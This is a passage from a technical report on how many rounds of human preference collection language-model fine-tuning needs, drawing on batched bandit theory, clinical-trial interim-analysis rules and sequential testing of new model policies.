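$$\frac{4{,}096}{\log 2}\,\log\left(1+\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4{,}096}\right) \approx 32{,}500$$

That is one update for every 31 comparisons. The rule can't trigger updates more often than this, and in a real project it might trigger far fewer. But a limit this high can't help a developer choose between three rounds and ten.

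The accompanying regret guarantee is no more useful. For linear bandits with very many options, the best possible worst-case regret is about $d\sqrt{T}$, which here is 4.1 million. If each decision adds at most 1 to the regret, even a learner that always made the worst choice would have a regret of at most 1 million after 1 million comparisons. The guarantee is informative only with more than $d^2$ comparisons, or about 17 million. For the weaker bound by Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the threshold is $d^3$, or about 69 billion.

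Preferences may depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions. Xiong and colleagues note that their analysis extends to more general reward models with a similar low-rank structure, and that judging politeness or sentiment takes a much simpler model than writing does. If only 100 directions matter, the ceiling falls to about 1,330 updates. With 10 directions it is 166, and with one it is 20. A smaller effective dimension makes the theory more believable, but the determinant rule's ceiling is still more than a handful of rounds.

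Random prompts are a better reason to expect few rounds. The determinant rule protects against contexts that arrive in the worst possible order, but a developer can randomize the prompts by shuffling them. The number of rounds is then about $\log\log T$, as in the methods of Ruan and colleagues and of Yu and Oh, and does not grow with the number of features.

But a bandit learner can choose any option on its list from the first step, while a language model's starting policy may almost never produce the best responses. Shuffling prompts does not change this. The $\log\log T$ schedules also rely on planned exploration, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

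### Features and preferences that change

The theory also assumes that the features stay fixed. In practice, developers usually train the whole reward model, so its features change with each round. Suppose the first reward model represents a real citation and an invented one identically. Two answers that differ only in that citation then have the same features, so comparing them adds nothing to the information matrix. The determinant rule would not trigger an update, even though people's choices could easily teach the model the difference. Changing the features also changes the determinant, so values from before and after an update are not comparable.

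The theory probably also underestimates the value of later rounds when the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. New labels can then correct errors that more labels like the old ones would not, as in the earlier example of answer length.

Users' preferences can also change. In the five-batch schedule for a million decisions, the last update comes after decision 640,000. If preferences changed just after that, the learner would make the remaining 360,000 decisions using outdated ones. Meta's reward models for CharacterFlywheel lost accuracy within a month, so a product with changing users may need regular rounds even if the first few were very successful.

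### Regret or the quality of the final model?

Regret counts every poor choice made during learning. But when a developer pays labellers to compare responses before release, a bad response provides useful data and harms no user, so only the final model's quality matters. Li and colleagues explicitly make this distinction. They measure the final policy's shortfall during training, and regret once users are receiving the responses.

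Keeping regret low during training and ending with a good policy can require very different algorithms. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give a version of their algorithm that only explores. Its policies may stay poor throughout training, so its regret can grow in proportion to $T$, but the final policy's error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

With a fixed list of responses, one round can be enough to find the best. Suppose there are ten responses and people compare each of the 45 pairs 1,000 times. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.6 points, so a response that beats each of the others at least 55% of the time will very probably come out ahead in all nine of its pairs. A second round isn't necessary for finding the winner, but it can save labels. A two-round plan could start with 100 comparisons per pair and drop the clear losers. If four responses remain, comparing their six pairs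 1,000 times each brings the total to 10,500 labels instead of 45,000.

A similar change appears in problems where each decision affects the next situation. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) reviews methods for tasks with $H$ steps and a limited number of situations and actions. Keeping regret low takes about $H\log\log T$ batches. If only the final policy matters, $2H$ rounds are enough, however many samples the learner collects.

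The factor of $H$ arises because the learner must find out, step by step, which actions lead to which situations. This isn't a problem when writing a single response, since adding a word to a text has a known result, but it is in a long conversation, where the user's replies are unpredictable. If each exchange counted as one step, a five-turn conversation would correspond to 10 rounds. However, real conversations have far too many possible situations for the theorem to apply directly.

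Practical reinforcement learning does not yet reflect these results. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), current methods reuse more of their data than earlier ones did but still change the data-collecting policy almost as often as they collect new samples.

### Which lessons carry over

The most reliable lesson is that the first few updates help the most. This holds for numerical rewards, for comparisons and under a KL penalty, regardless of the number of features. It also holds when only the final policy is evaluated, rather than regret, as the two-round result shows. The exact numbers of rounds do not carry over to language models, because they come from formulas that omit constants and assume a learner that can try any response.

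To reach higher quality, it also seems better to enlarge the rounds before adding more of them. A stricter target enlarges every batch in the analysis by Xiong and colleagues, and only the second batch in that of Zhao and colleagues, but it adds no rounds in either. This conclusion is weaker when the reward model can't represent people's preferences, because a larger batch from the same policy may only repeat its mistakes.

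Whether very few rounds are enough also depends on which responses people compare. The methods that need the fewest rounds either assume good coverage or plan their exploration to make up for poor coverage. A developer who samples nearly identical responses has neither good coverage nor planned exploration, so the theory doesn't justify cutting ten rounds to two.

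## How do clinical trials decide when, and how often, to look at their data?

Clinical trials schedule their looks at the data in advance, and each look requires stronger evidence than a single test at the end would. When a drug works, four looks before the final analysis cut the average number of patients by about 25–30%, and the first look accounts for well over half of that reduction.

Bandit theorists count lost reward, but trial statisticians worry that checking a trial's results too often may lead researchers to conclude that a useless drug works.

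### Why repeated looks produce false positives

A typical trial compares patients on a new drug with patients on a placebo. Researchers divide the difference between the groups by its standard error to get the z-statistic. If the drug does nothing, random variation pushes z above 1.96 or below -1.96 only 5% of the time, so a researcher who tests once with that cut-off has a 5% risk of a false positive.

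Suppose the researcher also tests halfway through and stops if z is already beyond 1.96. A useless drug passes the halfway test 5% of the time. In another 3.3% of trials, it fails halfway and passes at the end, so the total risk of a false positive is 8.3%. The second test adds less than 5% because the first test already used half of its data. With five equally spaced tests, the risk is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

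The risk keeps rising towards 100% as the number of tests grows. In *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, Zhou and Ji (2021) calculate it for a similar rule, which stops a trial of up to 1,000 patients once the estimated probability that the drug works exceeds 95%. The false-positive rate is 5% with one look, 13% with five, 17% with ten and 39% with a look after every patient.

The usual solution is a group sequential design. The researchers analyse the data after each planned group of patients has joined, and stop early if the evidence passes a cut-off strict enough to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Each analysis before the final one is called an interim analysis.

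### The Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming rules

Many sets of cut-offs keep the overall risk at 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same cut-off at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed cut-offs that start very high and fall with each look. The table compares the two rules for five equally spaced looks, in trials large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect the researchers planned for.

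| Look | Pocock cut-off for z | O'Brien–Fleming cut-off for z | Chance of success by then, Pocock | Chance of success by then, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.56 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.23 | 47% | 13% |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.63 | 67% | 47% |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.28 | 81% | 75% |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.04 | 90% | 90% |

The O'Brien–Fleming cut-off at look $k$ of five is

$$z_k = 2.04\sqrt{\frac{5}{k}}$$

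This amounts to requiring the same total lead at every look. If the drug group needs 40 more recoveries than the placebo group to win at the end, it also needs 40 more to win at the first look, when there are only a fifth as many patients. A useless drug would pass that first test about five times in a million.

Pocock's rule makes early success much easier, but it makes success at the final look harder. Suppose a trial runs to its last look and finishes with z at 2.2. That result would count as a success under a single test or the O'Brien–Fleming rule, but as a failure under Pocock's rule. Researchers who have waited years for a result may find that hard to accept. The O'Brien–Fleming rule avoids most such disappointments because its final cut-off is close to 1.96.

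### Spending the risk as data arrives

Both rules assume that researchers know how many looks there will be and when. But trials recruit faster or slower than planned, and the committee reviewing the data has to meet on particular dates. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed planning how quickly to use up the allowed risk instead of fixing the looks in advance. Statisticians write this risk as $\alpha$, so the method is called alpha spending.

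The schedule depends on the information fraction $t$, the share of the final statistical information that the trial has gathered so far. In a trial that measures blood pressure, this is roughly the share of patients with results. In a trial that measures survival, it is the share of the expected deaths. A spending function $\alpha(t)$ then gives the total risk that the trial may have used by that point. Two common choices imitate the older rules:

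$$\alpha_{\text{Pocock}}(t) = \alpha\ln\left(1+(e-1)t\right), \qquad \alpha_{\text{OBF}}(t) = 4 - 4\,\Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/4}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_{\alpha/4}$ is 2.24 when $\alpha$ is 5%.

| Information fraction | Risk used, Pocock type | Risk used, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5% | 0.0001% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 0.08% |
| 60% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
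| 80% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

At each look, the statistician sets the cut-off so that the chance of a new false positive equals the risk released since the last look. A trial that releases 1% at each of five looks has cut-offs of 2.58, 2.49, 2.41, 2.34 and 2.28. Using 2.58 again at the second look would release less than 1%, because many of the trials that passed it would already have stopped at the first look.

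This lets the committee add a look partway through. For example, a trial might allow a 2.5% risk of wrongly declaring the drug better, spend that risk in proportion to the information collected, and have looks at 20%, 50% and 100% of the information. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing, must then be below 0.0050, 0.0087 and 0.0161 at the three looks. If the committee adds a look at 75%, the first two limits stay the same, the new look gets a limit of 0.0102, and the final limit drops to 0.0124. The risk is guaranteed to stay within 2.5% only if the treatment results did not prompt the extra look, as they would if the committee added it because the drug was close to succeeding.

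### How many looks are worth having?

Extra looks lower the average size of a trial when the drug works, but they raise the maximum size, because stricter cut-offs require more data for the same chance of detecting the effect. The table assumes a 5% false-positive risk and a 90% chance of detecting the planned effect. It gives sizes relative to a trial with only a final analysis, which is set at 100.

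| Analyses, including the final one | Maximum size, Pocock | Average size if the drug works, Pocock | Maximum size, O'Brien–Fleming | Average size if the drug works, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 78 | 101 | 85 |
| 3 | 115 | 72 | 102 | 80 |
| 4 | 118 | 70 | 102 | 77 |
| 5 | 121 | 69 | 103 | 75 |
| After every patient | – | – | 105 | 69 |

With Pocock's rule, the first interim look reduces the number of patients a trial needs by 22 in every 100, the second by another 6, and the next two by 3 in total. Savings level off more slowly under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, where the four interim looks save 15, 5, 3 and 2 patients. Under that rule, checking after every patient would save only 6 more than four interim looks and a final analysis. Pocock's rule has no single figure for continuous checking because its cut-off rises with each look researchers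 add.

The saving shrinks further if results are slow. Suppose a trial enrols 100 patients a month up to 1,000 and measures each patient's outcome six months after they join. The first 200 patients have results at the end of month eight, by which time 800 have enrolled, so stopping then would reduce enrolment by only 200. ICH's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline from the council where drug regulators and industry agree on common standards, warns that interim decisions may not be worthwhile when enrolment is fast compared with the time to an outcome.

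Choosing better cut-offs can reduce a trial's average size as much as adding looks. In *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, Ham, Jasin and Zhao (2026) simulate many trials with and without a real effect, then search for the cut-offs that give the smallest average size within set error limits. Their cut-offs reduced the average by 5–10% compared with Pocock's rule and 25–35% compared with O'Brien–Fleming. They usually used much of the allowed error risk at the early looks.

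In the table, Pocock's rule beats O'Brien–Fleming by only about 9% at five looks. The comparison by Ham and colleagues fixes the maximum size, whereas the table makes each trial large enough to have a 90% chance of success, which probably explains much of the difference. Their objective also includes only the number of patients, and only at one assumed effect size. ICH gives reasons to be slower to stop. A trial that stops early has less data on side effects and on particular groups of patients, and doctors may not accept a result from a small sample unless it is overwhelming.

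### Stopping for futility

These savings don't apply if the drug does not work, because the trial will rarely pass an efficacy cut-off and so will nearly always run to its maximum size. With five looks, Pocock's rule makes such a trial about 18% larger on average than one with no interim looks, and O'Brien–Fleming makes it 2% larger. Trials therefore often add a futility rule, which ends them when success becomes unlikely.

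A simple futility rule stops the trial halfway if patients on the drug are doing no better than those on the placebo. A useless drug fails that test half the time, so trials of useless drugs use on average 75% of the planned number of patients. In a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the expected effect, a drug that has that effect fails the halfway test only about 1% of the time.

Choosing a stricter rule is harder because many committees look at conditional power, the probability of eventual success given the results so far, which depends on what they assume about the remaining patients. When z is 0.5 at the halfway point, conditional power is 51% if the drug works as well as the trial's design assumed and 4% if the current trend continues, so one committee could reasonably continue the trial while another stopped it.

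Stopping for futility cannot create a false positive. Zhou and Ji point out that it lowers the risk of one, because it ends some trials that would later have succeeded by luck. A binding rule uses this reduction to relax the efficacy cut-offs slightly, but the trial must then stop whenever the rule applies. If the committee continues anyway, the false-positive risk exceeds the stated limit. A non-binding rule leaves the efficacy cut-offs unchanged, so the committee can overrule it without exceeding the limit.

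ICH generally recommends non-binding rules, because a committee may have good reasons to continue, such as promising results on another outcome. Making the rule binding may also bring little benefit. In the halfway example, stopping lowers the risk of wrongly declaring the drug better from 2.5% to 2.47%, so the final cut-off would hardly change.

### Why early winners look too good

A trial that stops early for success usually overestimates the drug's benefit, because it is more likely to stop when chance has inflated the measured benefit. Suppose a trial uses the five-look Pocock design, and the drug improves the recovery rate by exactly the planned 10 percentage points. The trial stops for success at the first look only if the measured improvement is at least 15.2 points. About a fifth of trials reach that threshold, and their average estimate is 18.7 points, nearly twice the true improvement.

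The other trials have been unlucky on average, with a mean estimate of 7.7 points at the same look, but they continue. If none of them stopped before the end, new patients would make up 80% of their final data and pull their mean estimate up to about 9.5 points. The trials that stopped early keep their overestimates, so with that single early look, the average over all trials would be 11.4 points.

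O'Brien–Fleming cut-offs reduce the problem by making very early success rare. To pass the first look, a trial needs an apparent improvement of 31 points, which happens in one trial in a thousand. At the third look, where many successful trials stop, 10.4 points is enough.

Statisticians can adjust the estimate and its confidence interval, and ICH wants researchers to plan the adjustment before the trial starts. It also asks them to report two sets of results when a trial stops early, one from the interim analysis and one that adds patients whose data arrived while the committee was deciding. If the benefit is noticeably smaller in the second set, regulators will want an explanation.

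### Looking in order to change the trial

At each look in a group sequential trial, researchers either stop the trial or continue it as before. Other trial designs also let them use interim data to change what they do next, as a bandit learner does after each batch and a developer does after each round of preference collection.

One common change is to drop a treatment. AWARD-5, a diabetes trial, began with seven doses of the drug dulaglutide and used biweekly analyses to select two of them without pausing enrolment (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*). Selecting the dose with the best results also biases the estimate of its effect upward. If two doses are equally effective and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points, the better estimate will overstate that dose's effect by about 2.3 points on average. ICH warns that this bias occurs even when researchers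 choose the dose using a related measure instead of the trial's main outcome.

Trials can also change the chance that a new patient receives each treatment. I-SPY 2, a long-running cancer trial that has tested 23 experimental therapies, used monthly analyses to decide which therapies to promote, which to abandon and how to divide new patients among them. The idea goes back to William Thompson, who proposed in 1933 that each patient should receive a treatment with a probability equal to the current belief that it is best. This helps patients in the trial as well as future ones, so the goal is both to keep regret low and to learn.

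Researchers can also revise the number of patients, since the number needed depends on how much outcomes vary, which is often uncertain beforehand. If the standard deviation turns out to be 20% larger than expected, the trial needs 44% more patients. Researchers can estimate this variation without knowing who received which treatment, so the change carries little risk. Basing the new size on the drug's apparent benefit is riskier. ICH says that doing this with ordinary statistical tests can more than double the false-positive risk.

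Changing a trial partway through can also reveal its interim results. For example, staff who know the rule for enlarging the trial can work out the interim result from the new recruitment target. They might then recruit different patients or lose enthusiasm, and no statistical correction can undo that. ICH recommends keeping the interim results with an independent committee, allowing just a few possible new sizes, and telling hospitals only that recruitment has not finished.

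Outside events can change a trial so much that no plan made years earlier could have set sensible dates for looking at its data. REMAP-CAP, for example, was already studying pneumonia when the World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 pandemic, and within two days it was preparing to enrol COVID-19 patients. It eventually randomised more than 24,000 people across 66 interventions.

### Looking at any time

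E-values let researchers look at trial data whenever they like, without planning how often. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the drug does nothing. It can be thought of as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 unit and betting against the claim that the drug does nothing. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler should not expect to profit. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes fair bets has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. A trial can therefore stop for success whenever its e-value reaches 40 and keep its false-positive risk at or below 2.5%, however many times anyone has checked.

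For example, suppose a trial pairs each patient on the drug with one on the placebo and uses only the pairs in which exactly one recovers. If the drug does nothing, the recovered patient is equally likely to come from either group. The gambler multiplies the stake by 1.2 when the drug patient recovers and by 0.8 when the placebo patient does. If the true chance that the drug patient is the one who recovers is 60%, the stake grows by about 2% per pair and typically reaches 40 after about 180 pairs.

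The researcher has to choose the size of the bet, and a poor choice can cause a trial of an effective drug to fail. Multiplying the stake by 1.6 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is also fair if the drug does nothing. But with the same 60% success rate, the stake would shrink by about 8% per pair, and the trial would probably fail.

Being free to look at any time also reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a two-group trial with 20 equally spaced looks. A group sequential rule similar to O'Brien–Fleming detected the effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for e-values, so the e-value rule missed an effective drug twice as often. Both used about 140 patients per group on average. With continuous checking, the e-value rule had more power. The choice between the two therefore depends mainly on whether the looks can be planned. Ham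 and colleagues similarly recommend methods that are valid at any time for online platforms with many users, and group sequential designs for trials where every patient is costly.

Some Bayesian statisticians argue that extra looks need no correction. If the data so far imply a 94% probability that the drug works, the next result may raise or lower that figure, but its expected value stays at 94%. So a researcher can't count on reaching 95% just by continuing. On this view, regulators should care about the probability that this drug is useless given its data, and looks that found nothing don't change that probability.

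Zhou and Ji's figures show that the same stopping rule still approves 39% of useless drugs when researchers check the data 1,000 times. Both claims can be true because the Bayesian probability averages over drugs that work and drugs that don't, using the researcher's prior beliefs, while the false-positive rate covers only useless drugs. If the prior beliefs are too optimistic, the Bayesian figure will be too. As a compromise, Zhou and Ji propose testing a design on a plausible mixture of drugs and checking what share of its successes are false.

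In practice, many Bayesian trials are corrected for repeated looks. The Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine trial had a Bayesian design with four planned interim analyses, and its cut-offs kept the overall false-positive risk at 2.5%. Sokolova and Sokolov found that such a correction can be severe. With 20 looks, they had to raise the required probability from 97.5% to about 99.8%, and the power fell to 68.8%.

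### What regulators require

In the United States, the main guidance on changing a trial partway through is a 2019 document from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Sokolova and Sokolov, researchers must plan how to control the false-positive risk before the trial begins and must protect the trial from the influence of its own interim results. In January 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods. This draft allows researchers to define success by the false-positive rate, by the probability that the drug works, or by weighing the downsides of each possible decision.

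ICH's E20 would give regulators around the world a common standard. It covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and asks researchers to specify the following before the first patient joins:

- the number and timing of interim analyses
- what might change, and the rule for changing it
- the statistical methods for the interim and final results
- who will see the interim data

The draft sets no maximum number of looks. It says that researchers should generally limit the number and complexity of changes and should compare their plan with simpler ones, including a trial with no changes. One carefully planned look for efficacy or futility "may add minimal uncertainty", while a trial that changes several features at once may be hard to interpret. In comments to the European regulator, drug companies objected that justifying an adaptive trial seemed to take more effort than justifying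 an ordinary one, though they praised the guideline overall (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*).

ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline for consultation in June 2025, and FDA published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked "Not for implementation". In June 2026 the ICH assembly finalised only one guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). A news item beside GMP Publishing's *ICH* says that the assembly met again in November 2026 and adopted a guideline on the stability testing of drugs "among other things", but the item does not mention E20. Existing national and regional guidance remains in force until ICH agrees a final version of E20.

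## What would interim-analysis rules change in a labelling pipeline?

Interim-analysis rules would mainly change how a developer evaluates the new model after each round. In simulations using past judgments of machine translations, checking the results at planned points before all the judgments were collected reduced the number needed by 18%. The rules also limit the risk of false conclusions, such as that a new model is better when it isn't. They cannot determine how many rounds a model needs, because that depends on how much it learns from each one.

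### Which decisions the rules fit

After a round, the developer wants to know whether people prefer the new policy to the old one. The evaluation can closely resemble a placebo-controlled drug trial. Both policies answer the same randomly chosen prompts, people pick the better answer without knowing which policy wrote it, and the developer tests whether the win rate differs from 50%. Checking the results while votes are still arriving raises the false-positive risk, as in a trial, and the same cut-offs control it.

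With those cut-offs, the developer can end the evaluation early if the new policy has clearly won or if a worthwhile win has become unlikely. The rules are less suited to deciding whether to buy another round, because an evaluation measures what the last round achieved, and the developer still has to guess what the next one would add.

Interim-analysis rules would directly save evaluation votes, not training labels. In the earlier example of ten rounds with a check of 3,072 judgments after each, saving 18% would avoid about 5,500 judgments. Even that requires a contract that lets the developer cancel judgments not yet made.

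### Early looks in machine translation

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) tested interim analysis on two years of internal evaluations at Microsoft Translator. These covered 4,004 pairs of translation systems, with about 1,200 human judgments per pair on a 0–100 scale. Many of the evaluations were too small. For English-to-French systems, they could reliably detect only differences of at least 3.8 points, but the median difference between systems was 1.2.

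The team compared three procedures:

- a single test at the end, with a 5% false-positive risk
- three equally spaced tests, each requiring a p-value below 0.0221 under Pocock's correction
- the same three tests, with the evaluation also ending for futility if the p-value was above 0.5

They simulated each procedure 1,000 times per pair by drawing at random from the recorded judgments. Interim testing needed an average of 990 judgments to detect as many differences as a single test with 1,200. With three times as many judgments allowed, interim testing needed 27% fewer than the single test according to the abstract and 28% fewer according to the results section.

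A plan that allowed up to 2,300 judgments per pair used only about 1,200 on average. Most of the saving came from stopping early on pairs that were either very different (for success) or nearly identical (for futility), which left more judgments for borderline pairs. However, the futility rule made small differences harder to detect.

That drawback could matter more in preference fine-tuning, where one round may produce only a small gain, as CharacterFlywheel's rounds did before launch. The 18% figure also depends on Microsoft's mix of large and small differences, and it did not come from stopping a live evaluation.

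### Five looks at a new model

Suppose a developer plans up to 2,000 comparisons between a new policy and the old one, with a look after every 400. If the policies are equally good, the standard error of the win rate $w$ after $n$ comparisons is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so

$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\,(w - 0.5)$$

The table converts the five-look cut-offs from clinical trials into the number of wins the new policy needs.

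| Look | Comparisons so far | Wins needed, Pocock | Wins needed, O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 225 (56.3%) | 246 (61.5%) |
| 2 | 800 | 435 (54.4%) | 446 (55.8%) |
| 3 | 1,200 | 642 (53.5%) | 646 (53.8%) |
| 4 | 1,600 | 849 (53.1%) | 846 (52.9%) |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1,054 (52.7%) | 1,046 (52.3%) |

At the first look, the new policy has won 224 comparisons, or 56%. This gives a z of 2.4, so the policy is one win short of Pocock's cut-off of 2.413 and 22 wins short of the O'Brien–Fleming cut-off of 4.56.

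The developer continues, and by the third look the new policy has won 648 of 1,200 comparisons. Its win rate has fallen to 54%, but z has risen to 2.77 because there are now three times as many comparisons. That exceeds both Pocock's cut-off and the O'Brien–Fleming cut-off of 2.63, so the evaluation can stop with 800 comparisons unused.

The difference at the first look would have been significant under an ordinary test with a cut-off of 1.96, but using that test at all five looks would bring back the 14% false-positive risk.

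If the new policy's true win rate is 54%, Pocock's rule has a 90% chance of detecting the improvement and uses about 1,140 comparisons on average, which makes it attractive when votes are expensive. O'Brien–Fleming rarely stops at the first look, so it is better for a developer who also wants enough votes to examine particular languages or topics. The developer has to choose a rule before seeing any results, because picking whichever one the data pass would raise the false-positive risk again.

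Ties reduce the amount of information. If labellers call 30% of 400 comparisons ties and the developer leaves those out, only 280 usable votes remain. Scheduling interim analyses by the number of decisive votes is therefore safer than scheduling them by the total number of comparisons.

A release may also have to meet more than one criterion, such as helpfulness and safety. *Early Stopping Based on Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) divides the allowed risk equally among all criteria and looks. With two criteria, five looks and a total risk of 5%, the p-value limit for each test is 0.005. If each criterion has to succeed at two looks instead of one, the limit rises to 0.01.

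Dividing the risk between criteria is stricter than necessary if the developer will release the policy only when it passes the tests for both. A wrong release would then require the policy to pass the test for a criterion it does not meet, so each test could use the full 5%, spread over its interim looks.

### Sequential tests for language models

Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models, although much of the work uses automatic scores. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to 206 models that process both images and text. One experiment simulated deciding whether to replace a product's model, with testing stopped once the new model was at least 2 points better or such an improvement had become unlikely. Across 100 pairs of strong models, this used 63% of the test examples on average.

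The savings depended on how far apart the models scored. Pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the examples, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. The survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) also warns that close models may require almost the full benchmark. A developer should therefore expect large savings after a very successful round and small ones after a typical late round.

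Arviv and colleagues suggest using their method for human annotation too, but they did not test this. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* deals with people's choices between two models' answers. Its method, SERPANT, uses e-values, so the evaluator can stop at any time without planning in advance when to check the results. It also uses earlier results to choose which models to compare next, in a kind of tournament.

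This suits a public website where votes keep arriving. For a paid batch with a fixed maximum, planned interim analyses are usually better, for the same reasons as in clinical trials.

Checking results repeatedly causes even more errors when several models are being ranked. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false conclusion about the ranks in 30% to 51% of runs.

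A round can also produce several candidate policies. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving more human judgments to the models that are currently ahead. One of its methods makes a model's chance of receiving the next judgment proportional to one divided by the model's rank. With four candidates, the leader gets 48% of the judgments and the last-placed candidate 12%.

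When a developer picks the best of several candidate policies, the chosen one will tend to look better than it is, as the best-performing dose in a drug trial does. The developer should therefore compare it with the old policy on new prompts before concluding that the round worked.

### When a round gains too little

A futility rule needs a definition of a worthwhile gain. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest stopping a clinical trial once the upper end of the confidence interval for the drug's benefit falls below the smallest benefit that would matter to patients. A developer could apply the same rule by deciding in advance that a round is worth its cost only if the new policy wins at least 54% of comparisons with the old one.

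With five looks and Pocock's cut-off, the upper end of the range is

$$w + \frac{2.413 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the new policy has won 604 of 1,200 comparisons at the third look, or 50.3%. The upper end of the confidence interval is 53.8%, so the developer can rule out a 54% win rate and stop. Under this rule, the developer stops if the observed win rate is below about 48.0% at the first look, 49.7% at the second, 50.5% at the third, 51.0% at the fourth or 51.3% at the fifth.

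If the round produced no improvement, this rule has about a 90% chance of ending the evaluation by the fifth look, after about 1,140 comparisons on average. If the true win rate is 54%, the chance of wrongly giving up is at most 2.5%. A win rate between 51.3% and 52.7% at the fifth look neither establishes an improvement nor rules out a worthwhile one.

The simpler rule in the translation study, which stops an evaluation when the p-value exceeds 0.5, would be strict at the first of five looks. With a two-sided test, it would stop any evaluation with a win rate between 48.3% and 51.7% after 400 comparisons. A policy with a true win rate of 54% would fall in that range about one time in six.

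Another option is to stop when conditional power, the chance of eventual success, is low. *Let Them Peek* (2026), a paper on online product tests, averages this chance over the effects that are plausible given the data so far, instead of assuming one particular effect. In the earlier trial with z at 0.5 halfway through, conditional power was 51% or 4%, depending on the assumed effect. Averaging with no prior information gives roughly 10%.

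Ending collection is a bigger decision than ending an evaluation. One disappointing round may reflect uninformative comparisons or poor training settings, and the next could do better if the developer fixes them. CharacterFlywheel's twelfth version lost engagement, but the team corrected the cause and the next three versions improved. A developer could look for faults after the first failed round and stop collecting after a second failed round.

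Small gains can also add up. A policy that wins 52.3% of comparisons with its predecessor would fail the 54% rule, and a single test would need about 5,000 comparisons to have a 90% chance of detecting the gain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, four such steps produce a policy that beats the original 59% of the time, a gain that takes only about 320 comparisons to detect. Developers who expect small steps should therefore also compare each new policy with one from several rounds earlier, because a futility rule might otherwise end a project that is making steady progress.

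### A new model needs a new evaluation

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so researchers can pool the results from all patients. Each round of preference collection changes the policy, so pooling votes across rounds mixes results for different policies. Suppose the first round's policy wins 232 of 400 comparisons with the starting model, and the second round's policy wins 204 of 400. The pooled win rate is 54.5%, which passes Pocock's cut-off at the second look. But the second policy on its own wins only 51%, which gives a z of 0.4.

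The remedy is to freeze each policy before evaluating it and to start a new series of interim looks for each one. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI agents that modify themselves. The developer freezes each candidate, then collects a fresh sample to test it, and divides the total error risk among the candidates.

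Dividing the risk across rounds matters because each round adds another chance of a false win. If each round's evaluation has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the new policy, ten rounds with no real improvement have a 22% chance of producing at least one false win.

Training labels cannot replace this evaluation. Both responses in a training pair often come from the current policy, in which case the label doesn't compare that policy with the previous one. Developers may also choose difficult prompts or pairs of nearly equal quality because they are more informative for training. A win rate on those pairs could differ greatly from the one users would experience.

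An unbiased evaluation needs a random sample of the prompts that users actually send, with answers from both policies. The order of the prompts also matters because the evaluation may end early. Zouhar and colleagues point out that if labellers see the hardest items first, a model with fewer judgments can appear worse because it was judged only on hard items. The developer should therefore shuffle the prompts before the first look. After the evaluation, the developer can add the votes to the training data but should not use those prompts as a test again.

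### Reusing prompts across rounds

Using the same evaluation prompts throughout the project makes the rounds easy to compare. But if the team reads the prompts on which the policy lost and collects training data to fix those faults, the policy may improve more on the test prompts than on users' requests. Collecting new votes on the policy's new answers each round does not prevent this.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways repeated testing can lead a developer to accept a change that is not an improvement. The best of several candidates may have been lucky. Each round of testing adds another chance of error. Later candidates may adapt to the test set because earlier results on it shaped them. Fresh data in every round would remove only this last problem.

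Their experiment used a language model to propose changes to a program that classified types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round and the same test set throughout. The table gives the results over 30 runs with a test set of 2,000 examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | Changes accepted per run | False improvements, all runs | Final gain in accuracy |
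|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score on the test set | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Ordinary significance test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| Risk divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE, the team's method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

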